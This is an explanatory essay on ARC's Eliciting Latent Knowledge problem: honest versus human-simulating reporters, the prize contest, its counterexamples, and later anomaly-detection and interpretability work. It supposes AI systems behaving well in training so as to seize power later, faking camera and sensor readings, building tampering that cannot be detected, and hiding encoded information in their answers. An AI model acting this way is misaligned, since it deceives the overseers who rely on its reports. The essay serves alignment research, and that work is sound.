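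ARC's claim about inner alignment is more modest. An AI could behave well throughout training because it has worked out that this will help it gain power later. An honest AI would receive the same reward, so reward alone cannot select the honest one, just as it cannot select the honest reporter in ELK. ARC expected that techniques for choosing the honest reporter would probably carry over. The two problems are similar in form, but several of ARC's penalties rely on the direct translator, the honest reporter, being able to reuse what the predictor has already worked out. An honest agent need not have a similar advantage over a deceptive one. ARC also expected that its current methods would almost certainly fail in models large enough to contain their own learning or search processes, and inner alignment is mostly about such models.

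The third argument is that people who expect alignment to go well implicitly believe one of two things, according to Christiano and colleagues. One is that ELK will turn out to be easy in practice, perhaps because models trained on easy questions will answer hard ones honestly. The other is that people can put ELK off by first using weaker AI, whose work they can check, to reach a safer position. Nobody Christiano and colleagues had spoken to was willing to leave ELK unsolved for good, which would mean, for example, trusting an AI that builds a factory in Tanzania when nobody can tell whether the factory makes drones to kill everyone.

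Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, may solve ELK, but it doesn't remove the need to solve it. If one neuron represents the diamond, researchers can simply read it. In the cases ARC worries about, the diamond is represented by a very complicated function of many variables, and several readings look right. Researchers then need a rule for choosing among them, and that rule serves the same purpose as a penalty on reporters. The argument from optimism establishes that people have to solve ELK or avoid it somehow. Both optimistic beliefs could be true, in which case nobody would need a method that works in the worst case. ARC wanted such a method so that it wouldn't have to rely on either belief.

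### What ELK leaves out

ARC thought ELK contained much of the alignment problem, but listed several topics it leaves out. These include the complexity and incoherence of human values, the incentives of powerful optimisers, and the meaning of "agency" and "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI's willingness to accept correction). The list also includes milder forms of optimisation, decision theory, how to design a philosophically competent reasoner, and what it means to be honest or to understand a model. ARC expected some of these to come up again, but thought they would be easier to work on once a concrete case showed what the answer was needed for.

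The surprising omission is human values, because the plan for Cakey ends with a reward that is supposed to be safe to maximise. ARC justifies the omission by asking only for narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening, so the reporter doesn't have to teach anybody new concepts.

One of ARC's examples is a chair that looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. Even if an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields with no lasting objects, it should still say that this is the same chair, because that is how humans explain why it looks the same. If somebody has swapped the chair for a copy, or replaced it piece by piece within that minute, "nothing has happened to it" is plainly false, even though people could argue about whether the chair rebuilt piece by piece is the same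 one.

ARC treats the ship of Theseus, whose planks people replace over many years, in the same way. The reporter needs to distinguish the possible reasons why the ship still looks the same, one of which is that the people replacing the planks chose similar ones. It doesn't need to settle whether it is still the same ship. Likewise, ARC wants to know whether the people in a video look healthy because they are healthy, or because somebody faked that appearance with actors, a screen or machines in their brains.

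The requirement is limited by what people understand. If Alice asks Bob for a number from 1 to 10 and he says 7, people have no explanation beyond chance. ARC would accept "chance" as the answer even if tiny machines in Bob's brain had made him say 7. If Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, people can explain his answer by saying that he learned it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain, the reporter must not give this usual explanation.

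### Leaving the hard questions to later selves

ARC thought such limited answers might be enough because people could use them to protect their ability to decide the rest later. This is a form of indirect normativity, which means specifying an AI's goal through a process people would use to work out what they want, instead of stating the goal directly.

The process begins with what a person can judge now. Suppose an AI is considering whether to lock a door. With ELK, the owner can ask what happens to each possible version of herself over the next 24 hours, and may learn that one of them missed a meal. She picks the version she would most trust to make further decisions. The AI predicts whom that version would pick in turn, and so on through a long series of people who have had more time to learn. It then chooses the action it predicts the last of them would like.

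The AI doesn't need to know in detail what these distant people will want. Christiano and colleagues expect it to keep people safe, gather resources, and let them decide later how to use those resources. This assumes that keeping people safe takes fairly few resources, and that people are content for AI to do little more than the basics while they think. Small mistakes could also make the series of daily choices go wrong. If each choice had an independent 1 per cent chance of an error that nobody later corrected, the chance of a year without one would be under 3 per cent. ARC accepts this kind of risk as essentially inevitable, because people who live without AI also shape their future selves one day at a time.

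Manipulation is a more specific danger. Suppose a paperclip marketer finds a ten-second advertisement that will lead the owner, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. Narrow elicitation wouldn't flag the advertisement, because she has no concept of how it works. ARC suggests comparing it with the many other advertisements she might have seen. They all look equally acceptable to her beforehand, and nearly all of them lead to versions of her who think the paperclip plan is bad. The AI should go by what these versions generally conclude.

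But the majority can be wrong, as in ARC's example where most changes to the air would slowly drive people mad and few would leave them sane. The AI would then have to give extra weight to conditions like those people are adapted to. It would also have to answer questions about worlds that never come about, including ones in which an adversary acted differently. ARC says this could well remain an open problem after somebody solves narrow ELK, which substantially qualifies the claim that narrow elicitation might suffice.

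### Does the narrow problem stay narrow?

In the comments on ARC's announcement, Ramana Kumar distinguished observations that mislead people from states of the world that people can't interpret. The vault example illustrates the first, since the owner knows what a missing diamond is but could be fooled by a fake video. ARC's narrow version of the problem covers that case and leaves most of the second to the delegation scheme, which relies on a series of later selves. The argument that ELK is central to alignment therefore requires both a reporter that exposes fake videos and a working delegation scheme, which ARC had only sketched.

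Charlie Steiner doubted that there is a single state of "knowing all the facts". This matters because the definition of a narrow question refers to someone who understands what happened. The doubt matters little for the stolen diamond, because any sensible way of informing the owner would lead her to say that it is gone. It is more serious for questions where the order of explanation, or the concepts used in it, would change her answer. ARC would exclude such questions as ambiguous.

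*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. Suppose a method learned the right translation from a finite set of objective questions, and that this required understanding human values. Where would the information about values have come from, if nobody put it in the data? One commenter answered that it came from assuming that a true boundary exists between right and wrong answers. ARC can also reply that its plan gets values from the later selves. That works as long as the objective questions are free of value judgements, but the carbon-14 example suggests that this holds only away from borderline cases.

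ARC says the reporter needn't be right in ambiguous cases, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. But if the reporter can answer "yes, they are healthy" in such a case, a powerful search that rewards this answer may pick plans that lead there. ARC's best protection is to keep asking about causes. It may be unclear whether an object that an AI has assembled from atoms is a strawberry, but it clearly didn't grow on a plant whose seed came from a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. To use this protection, the owner would have to reject any plan whose history departs from the ordinary one, including harmless plans that work in ways she doesn't understand.

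## How did readers respond, and what followed?

ARC announced its report on 14 December 2021 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on AI safety, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for researchers. ARC invited readers to ask questions. LessWrong's moderators curated the post on 3 January 2022, selecting it for a wider audience. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, praised the report, but in February he wrote that he was "much more confused" about ELK.

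A commenter called Salutator doubted the goal itself, because training may never find a direct translator. If gradient descent never comes near one, ARC's penalties achieve nothing by favouring it. ARC had no proof to the contrary. In the rules for its later contest, it assumed that the predictor's and the human's pictures of the world both reflect one underlying reality, so some mapping between them exists.

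### More sensors and more experiments

Other readers tried to solve the problem. David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, suggested using a distance between human and machine states. ARC replied with a counterexample in which a box feeds the camera a simulation of the vault. If the distance depends on what anybody could later see or do, this vault counts as very close to one where the diamond is safe, since nothing the owner does afterwards will reveal anything suspicious.

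John Maxwell proposed using sensors that the predictor doesn't have to forecast. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano restated this idea and several others, and described a case in which each would fail. Suppose the owner hides a seismograph under the floor and shows its readings only to the people who label the training data. These people will sometimes notice tampering that the camera missed, so a reporter that imitates a person watching the camera gets those cases wrong. But training could produce a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of every sensor and works out what a person would conclude from all of them. It might infer where the hidden sensors are from the owner's past behaviour. When unsure, it could predict what a sensor would show and imagine the person seeing that reading.

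Maxwell's proposal goes further by using hypothetical sensors. Developers would install randomly chosen sensors, train a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description, and then query it about many sensors that nobody had installed. But every training example involves a real sensor. If the model has information that there is no seismograph under the floor, it may treat a description of one as a sign that something odd has happened to the dataset, and predict whatever would appear there in that case. Even if the model handles imaginary sensors sensibly, the vault's AI might search for sensors and tamper with any it finds. The correct prediction for a hypothetical sensor would then be the faked reading.

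Ramana Kumar proposed adding a separate output, or head, to answer the question "Am I tricking you?" Training such a head requires cases where people find out they were tricked, and two of the proposals Christiano considered relied partly on new experiments to expose tricks. For example, an AI assistant might guide the owner through building an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty. But an assistant rewarded for exposing tampering could do the tampering itself and produce convincing evidence of fraud in a room where nothing was wrong.

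One could try to distinguish revealing an old trick from staging a new one by counting steps, on the assumption that revealing takes fewer. Christiano imagined an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering that takes N steps to undo. If it spends 200 steps, undoing the tampering takes only 10, and the test works. If it spends 1,600 steps, undoing the tampering takes 150, but somebody could stage a crude new trick in little more than 100, so the room with the most thorough tampering looks less suspicious than an untouched one.

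Another hope was that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering. A plan that shows the camera a false picture of the diamond could, with a small change, show it something impossible, which anyone would notice. Christiano replied that some plans may be brittle. The AI could first compute a hash of its next 50,000 actions (a short code that changes if any action changes), then install a device that cuts its own power if the actions don't match. Changing one action would then stop the tampering instead of making it visible.

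These cases are far-fetched, and Christiano claimed only that they were possible. He conceded that the hopes behind the proposals might hold in practice. His examples rule out extra sensors as a worst-case solution, but they are no reason for an owner to leave the sensors out.

### The contest

In January 2022 ARC began offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals, even ones that didn't solve ELK. It listed nine features of a hard case, such as a human simulator that needs far less computation than direct translation. Any strategy that survived all nine together would earn at least $5,000, because the breaker would then have to invent something new. The full $50,000 was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC also gave Dalrymple, Kumar, Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit between $1,000 and $5,000 each for proposals they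 had already made.

Holden Karnofsky promoted the contest as the "ELK game" in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, his own proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. The first round covered 30 proposals from 25 people, and ARC awarded $70,000.

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and none came near the $50,000 maximum. ARC said that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but that most explored approaches it had also considered. It had underestimated how much the proposals would overlap. This may be partly because ARC had told entrants in the instructions that better data alone probably wouldn't work and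 that they should look for a loss that depends on the model's internal structure.

ARC also intended the contest to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. Jacob Hilton, who won prizes in the first round, is now ARC's vice-president of research.

### What won, and how it failed

Many entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a bad reporter can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal variables as a source of randomness. If people who saw the video would think the diamond 90 per cent likely to be safe, the reporter randomly answers "safe" nine times in ten and "stolen" otherwise. These answers give the owner no new information. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these entries received only honourable mentions.

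The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that vary in a useful way. In the most common version, a second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal variables, and the reporter earns a reward when the guesses are good. Random answers no longer help the reporter much, but it can still earn the reward by encoding information in its choice of words, or by answering arbitrarily when people don't know the answer.

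Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no questions that nobody can check, and each has a 90% chance that the true answer is "yes". Honest answers carry about 9 bits of information on average, but a code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often can carry 20. Entrants tried to block such codes by restricting the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center replied that some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon, are almost unconnected to the other answers. Developers could leave out questions about the Moon, but not questions about tampering. Whenever people think tampering is possible, there are many facts they cannot determine from what they see, including whether any tampering took place.

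Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round for requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world produce only small changes in its answers. For example, a robber might try ten times to put a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second at first and half as long each time after, until the tenth screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator reports a theft nine times and then says that all is well. The proposal resembles the one by Taylor and colleagues for features that change slowly, and has a similar weakness, since somebody has to define a small change. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change to its internal state but may mean that the diamond is stolen rather than safe, in which case an honest reporter's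 answer would have to change abruptly.

Hilton, Karnofsky and others tried to limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read. If the reporter chooses what to read, it can still stop early whenever a few variables are enough to predict what people will believe. Forcing it to read the same few variables every time would prevent this, but a predictor might keep a growing list of facts and store each one wherever there is room, and an honest reporter couldn't find them by reading the same variables each time. Showing many reporters different random parts of the predictor doesn't help if a human simulator needs much less information than a direct translator, because nearly every part that is enough for the direct translator is also enough for the human simulator.

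Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant known as "P", suggested compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version would have to contain the answers to many questions but too little information to reconstruct the video, which a human simulator needs. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that could work out what a person would believe and store only those beliefs, including the mistaken ones. ARC was unsure that any compressor could do this with a feasible amount of computation, because the simplest method has to list every possible world. It granted that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder".

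Abram Demski's entry tested whether the reporter's answers depend on one another in the right way. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches the reporter's answer from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone", rerun the later parts of the computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now made sense. A bad reporter could pass by checking one fixed part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it found any, it would treat them as a coded description of an imagined situation and give the answers a person would give if told to imagine that situation.

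The last group of winning proposals was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the one before, and adapt an honest reporter from one to the next. The Alignment Research Center connected this to a common optimistic view in machine learning that a model which learns honesty early will stay honest, because small updates are enough to preserve its honesty. The method fails if a predictor acquires a fundamentally new way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor might at first track individual cells and later track gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Even if the predictor relies on the new method only slightly at first, an honest reporter needs an entirely new translation for that method, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler.

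ARC found a counterexample to every winning entry, so none of them met its worst-case standard. But some of the counterexamples are more damaging than others. The one against random answers relies only on what ARC had already assumed, while the ones against compression and the improved versions of the second-AI proposal each rely on a further pessimistic assumption about what a bad reporter can compute. Someone looking for a method that works on real networks would have more reason to test those two approaches.

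### A year later

In January 2023, Vaniver, Akash, Alex Altair and Ben Pace reviewed ARC's report for LessWrong's annual review, in which users reassess posts at least a year old. They valued it for giving researchers a concrete problem to share, but found it long, dense and lacking in context.

Christiano and colleagues had expected that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving ELK, or at least to understanding what makes it so difficult. Christiano had put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. Nobody had solved ELK by the end of 2022. The contest had shown in more detail how particular strategies fail, but it had given no general reason why every strategy must fail, so the optimistic forecast came true only on a generous reading. The 25 per cent estimate fits the outcome better, since it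 made failure more likely than success. Whether a worst-case solution exists is still unknown, because nobody has found one or shown that there can't be one.

### From answers to reasons

By the end of 2022, ARC had a different plan. The original report had suggested examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, as well as checking that they are. A bad reporter could learn to pass the consistency checks, but this wouldn't matter if developers could see that its answers agreed only because it had learned to pass them.

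The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) applied this idea to the predictor itself. Researchers start with many cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. They look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's parameters, of why it keeps forecasting a diamond in these cases. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, the researchers check whether the same explanation applies.

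If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, not because the atoms stayed where they were. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here somebody engineered a huge disturbance to leave everything looking the same.

In mathematical terms, let f(x) measure how strongly the model predicts a diamond on camera for input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the method asks how much of the difference

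f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in the trusted cases, and how much comes from something new. The owner wouldn't have to learn what had happened, only that the usual explanation had failed. This avoids much of the translation that defeated the earlier proposals. The drawback is that a harmless but unfamiliar way of protecting the diamond could also set off the alarm.

The plan depends on a definition of "explanation", which ARC didn't have. Strict proof is infeasible for a large network, so ARC looked for something weaker. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes its attempt. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. If two cameras each show a diamond in 10 per cent of cases, one would at first expect both to show it in 1 per cent. If both show it in 10 per cent, the difference needs an explanation,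 such as a real diamond that both cameras can see. ARC called this open problem "currently central" to its approach to ELK.

ARC also suggested small test problems. In one, a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid has two sensors, at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In every training case, the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first because a single glider has travelled between them. The task is to recognise new cases in which two separate gliders happen to trigger the sensors with the same timing. ARC expected this to be easy as an instance of ELK, because the human simulator has no advantage there, but thought that solving it by comparing mechanisms would be much harder. It also warned that finding explanations for real networks might be impossible.

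### Where the problem stands

ARC has since moved away from the approaches in its original report, according to a summary of its overview *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. It now works mainly on finding explanations at all for what neural networks do. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano announced that he was back as executive director and described two bets: that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely, and that finding one is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He thinks there is about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI much more capable than people makes its researchers' work obsolete. That figure covers a broader programme than ELK, so it doesn't replace his earlier estimate of 50 per cent.

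The post never mentions ELK by name, though one of its examples is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano writes in a footnote that explanations should also help researchers define a loss in terms of what causes a regularity. This is close to rewarding the vault when the diamond appears on camera because it is actually there. He adds that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because he expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck.

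Others have kept working on reading out what existing models know. *MechELK* describes a three-stage method for language models. The method first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find where the model stores an answer. It then alters those features to check that they affect the output, and finally steers the model's activity to bring the answer out. It reached 84.7 per cent accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. That was 6.2 per cent better than contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that looks for an internal signal with opposite values for a statement and its negation. When the model's own answer was wrong, the new method recovered 78.3 per cent of the knowledge that the model had but didn't express.

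These results support ARC's premise that a model can represent a correct answer and still give a wrong one. They don't show which of ARC's two reporters the method found. TruthfulQA distinguishes the truth from popular belief, but people wrote its answer key, so a reporter that predicts what a well-informed person would say could score as well as one that translates the model's latent knowledge.
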